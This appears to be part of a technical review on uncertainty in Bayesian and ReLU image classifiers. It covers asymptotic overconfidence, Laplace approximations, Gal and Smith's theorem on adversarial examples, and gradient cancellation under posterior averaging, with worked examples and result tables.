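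Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if you multiply almost any input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1. The proof follows the straight ray from the origin through $x$. A ray cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the region. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. Its probability is

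$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}\exp\bigl(-\alpha\langle v_k-v_l,x\rangle+a_l-a_k\bigr)}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows. The theorem says "almost any" input because of possible ties for the largest value. It also assumes that no two classes have the same $v$ in a region, and Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

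Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by a constant, only increases the $\alpha$ needed to reach a given confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the network assigns high confidence to these inputs far from the data.

The effect does not need enormous scaling factors. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident, the median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers clipped these values to that range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images for each of four data sets.

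The architecture contributes to overconfidence far from the data too, so Kristiadi and colleagues are only partly right to call the missing uncertainty about the weights the primary cause. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a training point, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data, even with a single setting of its weights.

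### Averaging over a Gaussian

A two-class network has a Gaussian posterior over its last-layer weights, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The earlier layers are fixed and turn the input into features $\phi(x)$. The logit $a$ is a weighted sum of these features, so it is also Gaussian, with mean $m=\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $v=\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. For a posterior over all layers, Kristiadi and colleagues linearize the network around the MAP weights. The variance is then $d^\top\Sigma d$, where $d$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights.

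The Bayesian probability of class 1 is the average of $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ over this Gaussian:

$$p=\int\sigma(a)\,\mathcal N(a\mid m,v)\,da$$

This integral has no closed form. The probit approximation, which is much older than deep learning, replaces $\sigma(a)$ with another S-shaped curve, $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. *MALIBO* (2023) explains that $\lambda$ makes the two curves' slopes equal at zero. The slopes there are $1/4$ and $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $\lambda^2=\pi/8$.

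Now the integral is easy. $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that $\varepsilon/\lambda$ is below $a$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Averaging over $a$ gives the probability that $a-\varepsilon/\lambda$ is positive. This difference is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v+8/\pi$, so the average is $\Phi\bigl(m/\sqrt{v+8/\pi}\bigr)$. Replacing $\Phi$ by $\sigma$ again gives

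$$p\approx\sigma(z),\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v}}$$

The numerator is the MAP logit, and averaging divides it by a factor that increases with the variance.

Far out along a ray, the features are affine in $\alpha$, just as the logits were: $\phi(\alpha x)=\alpha Ux+c$ for some fixed matrix $U$ and vector $c$. The mean of the logit therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Its variance grows with $\alpha^2$, so the standard deviation also grows in proportion to $\alpha$. In the ratio the two cancel:

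$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}|z(\alpha x)|=\frac{|\mu^\top Ux|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,(Ux)^\top\Sigma\,(Ux)}}$$

The MAP logit goes to infinity and takes the confidence to 1, but the averaged classifier's confidence levels off below 1.

Suppose the logit at an input far from the data has mean 6 and standard deviation 10. The MAP estimate gives class 1 a probability of $\sigma(6)=0.998$. Averaging over the posterior gives 0.72, both by the approximation $\sigma(z)$ with $z=6/\sqrt{1+39.3}=0.95$ and by exact integration. If we scale the input by ten and ignore the small constants, the mean becomes 60 and the standard deviation 100. The MAP probability rises to 1.000, while $z$ is 0.96 and the averaged probability stays at 0.72.

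The probability of 0.72 is close to the share of plausible networks that favor class 1. At this distance, nearly every plausible network assigns a probability close to 1 to one class, but for about 27% of them that class is class 0. The predictive entropy is about 0.59 nats both before and after scaling. Expected entropy accounts for 0.11 nats of this before scaling and 0.01 after, so the uncertainty after scaling is almost entirely epistemic.

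### The last layer and the prior variance

For the last-layer version, Kristiadi and colleagues proved a bound that holds in every direction:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\sigma(|z(\alpha x)|)\le\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the posterior covariance, which is the variance in the direction the data determine best. The right-hand side is always below 1, but it can be too close to 1 to be useful. For example, if the weight vector has length 5 and the smallest variance is 0.01, the bound is $\sigma(80)$. The actual limit may be much lower, depending on the direction of the input.

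How much confidence remains therefore depends on $\Sigma$. In the Laplace approximation,

$$\Sigma=\left(H+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I\right)^{-1}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of each weight and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss at the MAP estimate. In a direction with curvature $h$, the posterior variance is $\sigma_0^2/(1+\sigma_0^2h)$. With $\sigma_0^2=1$, it is 0.09 in a direction with curvature 10 and 1 in a direction about which the data contain no information. Making $\sigma_0^2$ smaller brings the predictions back towards those of the MAP estimate. Making it larger lowers confidence everywhere, including on ordinary inputs, and on the spheres a wide prior left the Laplace approximation unsure about every point.

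Kristiadi and colleagues chose $\sigma_0^2$ after training instead of taking it from the weight decay. They looked for a value that gave low loss on validation images and high entropy on images of uniform noise. This is practical when only a trained network is available, but the resulting Gaussian need not approximate the posterior that the network was trained to maximize. Tuning on uniform noise also makes their main test easier, because the far-away test inputs were scaled-up uniform noise.

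By the theorem, any Gaussian over the weights keeps the confidence below 1, even if it is not a posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues checked this with a Gaussian that had the same variance in every direction. Confidence again levelled off far from the data, but near the data the uncertainty did not follow the shape of the training set. The curvature $H$ provides that shape, so only this part of the benefit comes from using the data.

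### Results on scaled noise

The table shows some of their results for the last-layer Laplace approximation. Confidence is the highest class probability, averaged over images. The detection score is the chance that a random test image receives higher confidence than a random noise image, so 50 is equivalent to guessing and 0 means the noise image always receives higher confidence. Both are in per cent. The multiplier is $\alpha$.

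| Task and noise multiplier | Test confidence, MAP → Laplace | Noise confidence, MAP → Laplace | Detection score, MAP → Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes, 100 | 99.9 → 79.4 | 100.0 → 67.5 | 0.2 → 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes, 100 | 96.3 → 76.4 | 98.9 → 50.6 | 11.3 → 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes, 2,000 | 97.1 → 92.8 | 98.7 → 17.4 | 10.9 → 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, 2,000 | 81.2 → 74.6 | 99.5 → 5.9 | 2.8 → 99.9 |
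| MNIST, ten classes, 2,000 | 99.2 → 98.4 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 0.1 → 9.6 |

In most rows, the MAP networks were more confident about noise than about real images, and the Laplace approximation almost completely reversed this. It also required little compute. Fitting it to the CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. A Laplace approximation over all layers took 151 seconds to make the same predictions.

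The last row shows a failure. The theorem covers only two classes, but its logic should apply there too. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the posterior variances may have been too small, which would put the limit itself close to 1. The all-layer approximation did much better on this task, with a noise confidence of 55.6% and a detection score of 97.3.

One drawback in the two-class rows is that confidence also dropped by 20 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, although the predicted labels did not change. Some of the reduction on strange inputs is therefore a general drop in confidence rather than a specific response to them. On photographs of house numbers, the ten-class CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the detection score rose only from 95.8 to 96.4.

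### Where the guarantee stops

Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera or file could supply a noise image multiplied by 2,000, and an attacker who must submit a valid image cannot take $\alpha$ to infinity. Kristiadi and colleagues tested an attack within this limit in their appendix. They started from uniform noise and used PGD to raise the MAP network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and keeping the result a valid image.

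On these inputs, the last-layer Laplace approximation was 99.7% confident for CIFAR-10, with a detection score of 9.1, and 100.0% confident for CIFAR-100, with a score of 0.2. Applying the approximation to all layers hardly helped on CIFAR-10, where confidence was still 99.2%. The best result was on MNIST, where the all-layer version had 91.3% confidence and a score of 69.2. The attack targeted only the confidence of the MAP estimate, not the uncertainty.

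They then ran the same attack starting from noise already multiplied by 2,000 and let the inputs leave the valid range. The last-layer version's confidence for CIFAR-10 was 17.4%, the same as without an attack. The protection comes from the extreme distance from the data, and noise inside the image range is too close to be protected, no matter how little it resembles a photograph.

This can happen because, by the formula for $z$, confidence is high whenever the mean is large compared with the standard deviation, and at a moderate distance nothing prevents an attacker from finding such a point. The last-layer version also has no uncertainty about the features, the same weakness it showed on the spheres. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a limitation of the method, and the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes giving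 uncertainty to only some of the weights as a heuristic.

The theorem doesn't protect against small perturbations of real images either. Suppose an attack moves the logit's mean from 5 to −5 while its standard deviation stays at 1. Then $z$ goes from 4.2 to −4.2, and the averaged classifier assigns 98.6% probability to the wrong class.

Even where the variance rises, the method can lower confidence in the MAP estimate's label but can't change it. The denominator of $z$ is positive, so $z$ has the same sign as the MAP logit, and the two classifiers choose the same label for every input. This also holds without the probit approximation, because a Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so the exact average of $\sigma(a)$ is above one half precisely when $m$ is positive.

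Kristiadi and colleagues count the unchanged boundary as an advantage, and in ordinary use it is, because adding the Laplace approximation cannot reduce accuracy. Under attack, it also means that robust accuracy equals that of the MAP estimate unless the classifier may refuse to answer, so any defence has to come from flagging inputs. The labels can differ with more than two classes, or if one averages sampled networks without the linear approximation, but neither change is designed to correct an attack.

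### Fixes that keep a single network

One can also try to change a ReLU network's extrapolation directly, as Hein and colleagues did through training. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), adds noise images to every batch. For each noise image, it uses PGD to find the nearby image on which the network is most confident, then penalises that confidence.

On CIFAR-10 this lowered the confidence on attacked noise from 100.0% to 11.2%, close to the ideal 10% for ten classes. Test error also fell, from 8.87% to 8.44%. Confidence on attacked photographs dropped from 100.0% to 63.3%, although the network had never trained on any. However, confidence still separated attacked photographs from clean ones no better than guessing, with a detection score of 51.2.

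The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET, because the network is still piecewise affine. With ACET, the median factor by which noise must be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On MNIST it rose from 1.5 to $3\times10^{15}$, which is large enough to solve the problem in practice.

The Laplace approximation covers this gap. Kristiadi and colleagues added it to the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET, and the confidence on far-away noise fell from 100.0% to 16.0%. On attacked noise within the image range, it fell only from 78.1% to 76.8%. (The 78.1% is much higher than the 11.2% of Hein and colleagues, perhaps because their attack started from smoothed noise like that used in training, while this one started from unsmoothed noise.) Training thus accounted for most of the reduction in confidence at short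 range, and the Gaussian approximation for most of it at long range.

Later work showed that a point estimate can also have a guarantee against high confidence far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a classifier with models of the data's density, so that the predicted class probabilities become uniform where the density of ordinary data is negligible. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, used a simpler method that needs no density model. They add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and compute its logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. Far from the data, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, but the extra logit grows with $\alpha^2$ and eventually exceeds them.

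For instance, let the logit of an ordinary class be $6\alpha$ and that of the extra class be $0.1\alpha^2-10$. The ordinary class has the larger logit at $\alpha=1$ (6 versus −9.9), but the extra class does at $\alpha=100$ (990 versus 600).

Rashid and colleagues measured the share of outliers a classifier accepts when its threshold admits 95% of ordinary images. Their method accepted no far-away noise on any of five data sets, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted all of it. On more realistic outliers, their method lowered the CIFAR-10 rate from 51.1% to 6.0%. An extra class without the squares did about as well on these outliers, at 5.7%, but was unreliable on far-away noise. The squares evidently matter only far from the data, and the improvement nearer the data comes from training on 300,000 unrelated images.

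A similar repair exists for Bayesian networks. Confidence that levels off below 1 can still be high, so Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, added a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with $\alpha^3$ far away. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, $z$ goes to zero, and every class ends up with equal probability, however many classes there are. Adding a variance of $\alpha^3$ to the worked example lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.72 to 0.57 at $\alpha=1{,}000$.

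By the measure that Rashid and colleagues used, a version tuned on noise images accepted 24.2% of outliers for CIFAR-10, compared with 29.8% for the last-layer Laplace approximation and 38.9% for the MAP network. Rashid and colleagues tested different networks and outliers, so these figures do not show which repair is better. Both repairs get their guarantee from a term designed to grow faster than the logits. Kristiadi and colleagues take the variance of the added function essentially from the prior and do not learn it from the labels.

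Training a point-estimated network to report its own uncertainty doesn't make that uncertainty reliable far from the data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* describes a network that turns two-dimensional codes into images of digits and also outputs a variance. The variance was sensible near the training codes, but it was lowest, meaning the network was most confident, far away from them. Like any other output, an explicit uncertainty output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate when it is far from the data. When the variance came from a Gaussian over the weights instead, it was also sensible far from the data.

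Some architectures avoid the original problem. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer and is standard in transformers, keeps the logits bounded however large the input becomes. The network's confidence therefore cannot approach 1 as the input grows, although the bounded logits may still be large enough to give a probability of 0.999.

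## The claim that an ideal Bayesian network has no adversarial examples

The spheres experiment tested the posterior on the data manifold, and the Laplace approximation limits confidence far from it. Gal and Smith proved that a Bayesian network with two ideal properties has no adversarial examples anywhere, whether on the manifold, just off it or far from it. This is the strongest theoretical claim for the posterior as a defence, but the two properties already contain much of the conclusion.

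### The two conditions

The theorem concerns a two-class network whose predicted probability $p$ for class 1 varies continuously with the input. A prediction is confident if $p$ is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small probability such as 0.1, not a perturbation size. An input is adversarial if it lies far from the training data and still gets a confident prediction, or if a small perturbation has changed its prediction from confident in one class to confident in the other. An input with an uncertain prediction never counts as adversarial, even when an attacker caused the uncertainty.

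The first condition is that the network shares every invariance of the data. An invariance is a transformation $T$ that leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so that $p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid T(x))$, such as shifting a photograph of a cat by a few pixels. Gal and Smith apply all such transformations to all training points, which yields an augmented training set that may be infinite and is used only in the proof. The ideal network outputs exactly 1 on augmented points of class 1 and exactly 0 on those of class 0, under every weight setting in the posterior. This requires that no training point carries both labels.

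The second condition concerns epistemic uncertainty. Around each augmented training point, draw a ball within which the prediction stays confident. Everywhere outside these balls, the mutual information between label and weights must satisfy

$$I(y;w\mid x,D)>H(\epsilon)=-\epsilon\log\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log(1-\epsilon)$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$ the threshold is 0.325 nats. If each plausible network is nearly certain of its own answer, meeting it requires more than a tenth of them to disagree with the majority. A MAP estimate cannot meet the condition because its mutual information is zero at every input.

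### The proof

The balls exist because the posterior predictive $p$ is continuous. At an augmented training point of class 1, every plausible network outputs 1, so $p$ is 1 as well. It therefore stays above $1-\epsilon$ within some radius $\delta$ of that point. Similarly, $p$ stays below $\epsilon$ around points of class 0.

If an input lies inside a ball, the network confidently assigns it the label of the training point at the centre, so no perturbation within the ball flips the class. Balls of opposite classes can't overlap, because $p$ would have to be both above 0.9 and below 0.1 in the overlap.

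If the input lies outside all the balls, the second condition applies. Predictive entropy is mutual information plus expected entropy, and expected entropy is never negative, so

$$H(p)\;\ge\;I(y;w\mid x,D)\;>\;H(\epsilon)$$

The entropy of a two-class prediction is symmetric about $p = 1/2$ and highest there, so if the entropy is above $H(\epsilon)$, $p$ lies strictly between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. The prediction is then not confident, so the input is not adversarial, and the argument now covers every input.

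The second condition is slightly misworded. At the edge of a ball, continuity keeps $p$ at or beyond the confidence threshold, so the entropy there is at most $H(\epsilon)$, while the condition requires more than $H(\epsilon)$. No continuous network that recognises both classes can satisfy the condition as written. Two thresholds fix this. For example, the balls can be regions where $p$ is above 0.9 or below 0.1, while a prediction counts as confident only if $p$ is above 0.95 or below 0.05. The mutual information outside the balls then has to exceed only $H(0.05)$, or 0.199 nats, and the same proof still works.

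### How much the conditions assume

For inputs away from the training data, the second condition nearly assumes the theorem's conclusion. The condition is that the network is uncertain on those inputs, and the conclusion is that it is not confident on them. Gal and Smith acknowledge this limit, writing that they do not give an existence proof and that the definition cannot hold for every architecture.

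The first condition is also stronger than it looks. Its definition of an invariance allows any transformation that preserves the label probabilities of the training points, including one that replaces a photograph of a cat with an unrelated photograph of another cat. Taken literally, this definition puts every input with a definite label in the augmented set, provided the training set has an example of each class. A network that shares every such invariance therefore classifies every valid image correctly.

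In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) objected that it is unclear how to check the conditions in practice, because the network would have to be tested against all the symmetries of the data. Gal and Smith's partial answer is to take low test error as a sign that a network has learned the relevant invariances, since a classifier with zero expected error gives $x$ and $T(x)$ the same, correct label almost everywhere. The spheres experiment showed that this is weak evidence, because an attacker can find errors even when an error rate of, say, one in a hundred billion is too low to distinguish from zero on a test set.

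The theorem also puts no upper limit on the radius of the balls. A network that stays confident far from its training points has large balls, and the proof treats strange inputs inside them as ordinary.

### Invariance and refusal

The theorem is more useful for distinguishing two tasks than as a guarantee. Gal and Smith examine several kinds of classifier on the spheres data, each with a finite training set.

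| Classifier | Confident errors on the spheres | Confidence far from the data | New points it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | Nearly all |
| Ordinary network, rotation-invariant | None | Possible | All |
| Ideal Bayesian network, no invariance | None | None | Almost none |
| Ideal Bayesian network, rotation-invariant | None | None | All |

Uncertainty prevents confident errors, and invariance keeps the classifier from refusing to classify nearly every input. Without invariance, a ball of confident predictions around a point on the inner sphere can have a radius of at most 0.3 before it reaches the outer sphere. In 500 dimensions, a thousand such balls cover less than $10^{-260}$ of the inner sphere. With rotation invariance built in, one training point per sphere is enough to cover both spheres.

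Real posteriors can be confident on a wider range of inputs than the one in the third row. The MCMC model of Bekasov and Murray had no rotational symmetry in its prior, yet it was confident on most ordinary points, including those far outside any small ball around a training point. It therefore violated the second condition, but the attack still found no confident errors. Gal and Smith describe their conditions as sufficient in their title, but a network may be safe without meeting them.

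The ability to refuse also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for image classes that are spread widely enough through the space of possible images. The proof assumes that the classifier must assign a class to every input. Shafahi and colleagues note that a "don't know" answer could escape the bound, but that an attacker could still easily push images into the "don't know" region. Forcing refusals is a successful attack on a system that has to keep working, such as a camera on a car, and Gal and Smith's definition excludes it.

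A classifier can refuse to answer without computing a posterior. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can move an image's features any distance, but only along randomly chosen directions. They proved that if a classifier must always answer, the attacker succeeds nearly half the time or more for at least one class, however well separated the classes are. A nearest-neighbour rule that answers only when a training point is close enough can defeat the same attacker. Its error rate shrinks exponentially with the number of feature dimensions the attacker doesn't control. A tighter distance limit makes the rule safer, but it also refuses more ordinary inputs.

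Gal and Smith accept that a nearest-neighbour rule with a distance limit or a radial basis function network can also meet their conditions. They prefer the Bayesian network because a single distance limit suits only some regions of the input space, whereas a probability limit means the same thing everywhere. This practical argument depends on the probabilities being accurate.

### How fast uncertainty has to grow

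Whether any real network comes close to the second condition depends on how its uncertainty rises with distance from the data. This rise is easy to calculate for Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. Given a suitable prior, Bayesian networks approach Gaussian processes as their layers become infinitely wide. A Gaussian process has a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. With the RBF kernel, this covariance depends only on the distance $r$ between the inputs and fades over a length scale $\ell$.

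Suppose a classifier's logit has such a prior with a standard deviation of 10, and one training point of class 1 fixes the logit there at 10. At distance $r$, the posterior mean and variance are

$$m=10\,e^{-r^2/2\ell^2},\qquad v=100\left(1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

The falling mean and rising variance both lower the confidence. Averaged over the posterior, the probability of class 1 is 0.96 at half a length scale from the training point, 0.77 at one and 0.55 at two. It drops below 0.9 at about $0.67\,\ell$, which is the radius of the ball. The mutual information is about 0.23 nats at that radius and keeps rising further out. This toy classifier therefore meets the repaired second condition. It narrowly misses the first, only because its output at the training point is 0.99995 rather than 1.

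Whether such a classifier is useful depends on the length scale $\ell$. If $\ell$ is short, the balls are tiny and the classifier declines to classify most new images. If $\ell$ is long, a ball around a cat image may include images of dogs that were not in the training set.

Gal and Smith gave networks with sine activations, which converge to a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, as examples with suitable uncertainty, and reported that ReLU networks also behave well in practice. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) tested this with exact Gaussian processes and with HMC on small problems. For the RBF kernel, the uncertainty was roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density, which is what the theorem requires. For ReLU networks, the uncertainty did not follow the data reliably. In an infinitely wide ReLU network trained on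 pairs of MNIST digits, the inputs with the lowest uncertainty were not always digits. Inference was exact in this case, so a better approximation to the posterior would not have helped.

D'Angelo and Henning also found that the two conditions can conflict. They fitted data from a periodic function with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that only allows periodic functions. The periodic kernel cut the test error from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty stayed low far from the data because it continued the pattern indefinitely. Every structural assumption rules out some candidate functions, and epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among those that remain. Rotation invariance on the spheres happens to avoid the conflict. It only requires each candidate to take the same value at points the same distance from the origin, so the candidates can still disagree at distances not found in the data.

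### A data set with a known density

Testing whether a real network's uncertainty follows the data requires knowing where the data are dense, and nobody knows this for photographs. Gal and Smith therefore built a data set, Manifold MNIST, from a variational autoencoder, which pairs a network that compresses an image into a short code with a decoder that turns a code back into an image. They trained it on MNIST with two-number codes and kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4. For each class, they placed a small Gaussian bump on each code and added up the bumps to get an explicit density. They then drew 5,000 codes from the mixture of the three densities and decoded them into training images.

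The density of any image $x$, including one that an attacker has altered, follows by averaging over sampled codes $z_t$:

$$p(x)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(x\mid z_t)$$

Each term is the probability that the decoder would produce $x$ from that code. As Gal and Smith attacked an ordinary convolutional network, the density of the images fell. It was already low for images that still looked like the originals, so the attacks were moving images off the manifold.

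They next trained a Bayesian version of the network with HMC, laid a grid over the two-dimensional space of codes, decoded each grid point and measured the mutual information. Mutual information was low where the data were dense and high where they were sparse, and the correlation was strong. This is good evidence for the second condition on part of the input space. But every grid image came out of the decoder, so they all lie on a two-dimensional surface. The grid shows how uncertainty changes along that surface, from real-looking digits to garbled ones, and contains no images that an attack has pushed off it.

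### The attack on the HMC network

The attack experiment does use images off the surface. Gal and Smith used the momentum iterative method, a many-step gradient attack that accumulates the gradients of past steps and had won a competition in 2017. As a control, they added random noise of the same size. The entropies are averages over all perturbed images.

| Network and perturbation size | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
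|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Deterministic, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

At size 0.2, the attack changed nearly all of the deterministic network's labels, and the network gave the wrong answers with almost complete confidence. Against the HMC network, the attack succeeded on 32% of images, only nine percentage points more than plain noise, and the average prediction was quite uncertain.

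Random noise changed 23% of the HMC network's labels but only 3% of the deterministic network's, so the HMC network was much worse at classifying noisy digits. Its entropy was also nearly as high after noise as after the attack, so a threshold that rejected most attacked images would have rejected many noisy ones too. An average entropy of 0.59 is also compatible with some confident errors, but the theorem implies there are none.

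The attack itself raises a more serious doubt. To approximate an attack on an infinite ensemble, Gal and Smith drew a new network from the HMC samples for each gradient calculation, so each step followed the gradient of one random network. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain why this weakens an attack. Gradients differ between networks, so a gradient from a few samples deviates from the best direction. In their experiments, accuracy under attack fell as they used more samples to compute the gradient.

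Suppose the random part of one network's gradient is three times as long as the mean gradient. The cosine of the angle between the mean gradient and an average over $S$ networks is then about $1/\sqrt{1+9/S}$, which is 0.32 for one network, 0.73 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. A small step along the average makes that fraction of the progress that a step of the same length along the mean gradient would make.

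Däubener and Fischer add that many-step attacks draw new samples as they go, so a few per step may be enough. Momentum should help further, because it averages over steps. But averaging the gradients of single networks does not give the gradient of the averaged prediction. If network $i$ gives the true class probability $p_i$ and has loss $\mathcal{L}_i=-\log p_i$, the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is

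$$\nabla_x\left(-\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\right)=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Each network counts in proportion to the probability it still gives the true class. If one network gives it 0.9 and another, which already misclassifies the input, gives it 0.01, the first counts 90 times as much. An attack that picks between them at random spends half its steps on the second, which hardly counts. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the average, and they criticise another study for basing its attack on one randomly selected network. Their attack on the average broke HMC networks trained on ordinary MNIST, although with a larger perturbation of 0.3. The 32% in the table is thus best read as a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed.

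### Where dropout is wrongly certain

Gal and Smith also examined Monte Carlo dropout, this time on real MNIST digits. They mapped its mutual information over the two-dimensional space of codes and compared the map with HMC's. The two broadly agreed, but dropout failed the second condition in "holes", regions far from the training data where its mutual information was close to zero and HMC's was not.

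An attacker can find the holes without gradients. Gal and Smith laid a grid over the codes, measured the dropout network's uncertainty at each decoded point, and picked the points farthest from the training data where the network was still certain. The resulting images have no recognizable content. The network assigned a class probability above 0.9 in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a simple gradient attack, though the test used only 15 images.

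To fill the holes, they trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled their outputs. Separately trained networks tend to have holes in different places, so where one is wrongly confident, another may be uncertain. The ensemble's map had fewer holes but still had some. An ensemble of deterministic networks had larger holes, which suggests that dropout helps beyond the effect of varying the starting weights.

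Against the momentum attack on MNIST, an ensemble of four dropout networks lowered the success rate from 37% to 26% at a perturbation size of 0.1, but only from 91% to 79% at 0.175. Gal and Smith used mutual information to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. The detection score, where 50 again means guessing, was 63 for a single dropout network and 77 for an ensemble of five. When they counted only the attacks that changed the label, the scores were 61 and 74.

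Gal and Smith concluded that the main difficulty with practical Bayesian networks is approximate inference that does not raise uncertainty fast enough, and they called for better inference methods. The dropout maps support this for the networks Gal and Smith tested, since HMC filled the holes. Exact calculations by D'Angelo and Henning suggest that better inference may not be enough for ReLU networks, and that the architecture and prior would also have to change.

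## The claim that averaging over the posterior cancels the attacker's gradient

Gal and Smith's theorem requires a Bayesian network to become uncertain when an attack moves the input off the data manifold. Carbone and colleagues proposed a mechanism that does not rely on flagging uncertain inputs. They argue that, in an idealised limit, the gradients of the sampled networks point in opposite directions and average to zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no gradient to follow. They also reported that attacks on MNIST networks failed almost completely, but Feng and colleagues later overturned those figures. The case for cancellation therefore rests mainly on the theory.

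### The argument in the limit

Carbone and colleagues consider a network with far more weights than it needs, trained to convergence on unlimited data. They rely on earlier proofs that such a network reaches zero loss at every point of the manifold. They also assume that the manifold is smooth almost everywhere and that the prior is uninformative, such as a uniform distribution or a very wide Gaussian.

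If the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, moving along the manifold cannot change it. Their first lemma applies this to an input whose whole neighbourhood belongs to the manifold. The loss is flat there in every direction, so a gradient attack that stays in the neighbourhood cannot increase it. Such an attack can therefore succeed only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, and the gradient there must be orthogonal to the manifold. This fits the attacks on synthetic letters by Stutz and colleagues, which left the manifold almost at right angles.

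The second lemma concerns this orthogonal gradient, written $\nabla_\perp$. For almost every input $x$ on the manifold and any weights $w$ with a nonzero orthogonal gradient there, other weights $w'$ exist such that

$$f(\cdot,w')=f(\cdot,w)\ \text{on the manifold},\qquad \nabla_\perp \mathcal{L}(x,w')=-\nabla_\perp \mathcal{L}(x,w)$$

The proof adds a small bump to the network's function near $x$. The bump is zero on the manifold and tilts the function the other way off it, and a large enough network can represent the result. Both weight settings fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they have equal posterior density. Carbone and colleagues conclude that the gradients cancel:

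$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D)}\bigl[\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,w)\bigr]=0$$

An example with two networks shows how the gradients can cancel. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the manifold is the line $x_2=0$, and the true class near the point $(1,0)$ is 1. Network A has the logit $4+6x_2$ and network B has $4-6x_2$. On the line, both give class 1 a probability of 0.982. The slope of the loss in the $x_2$ direction is −0.108 for A and 0.108 for B, so the average is zero.

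An attacker who sees only A lowers $x_2$ by 1, which takes A's logit to −2 and its probability of the true class to 0.12. B's logit there is 10, so the average of the two probabilities is 0.56 and the label is still correct. The average stays above one half for every value of $x_2$.

So every network in the posterior may be easy to attack by itself, just as a MAP estimate may be, even though their average is hard to attack. Carbone and colleagues also expect accuracy and robustness to rise together in BNNs, since high accuracy suggests that the conditions of the theorem nearly hold.

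### Two gaps in the proof

A smooth loss that can't be negative has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, because zero is its minimum. So if a network has exactly zero loss at $x$, its loss gradient there is zero in every direction without any averaging. The same would be true of a MAP estimate. Cancellation matters only for the logit, or for a loss that is close to zero without reaching it, as in the example with A and B.

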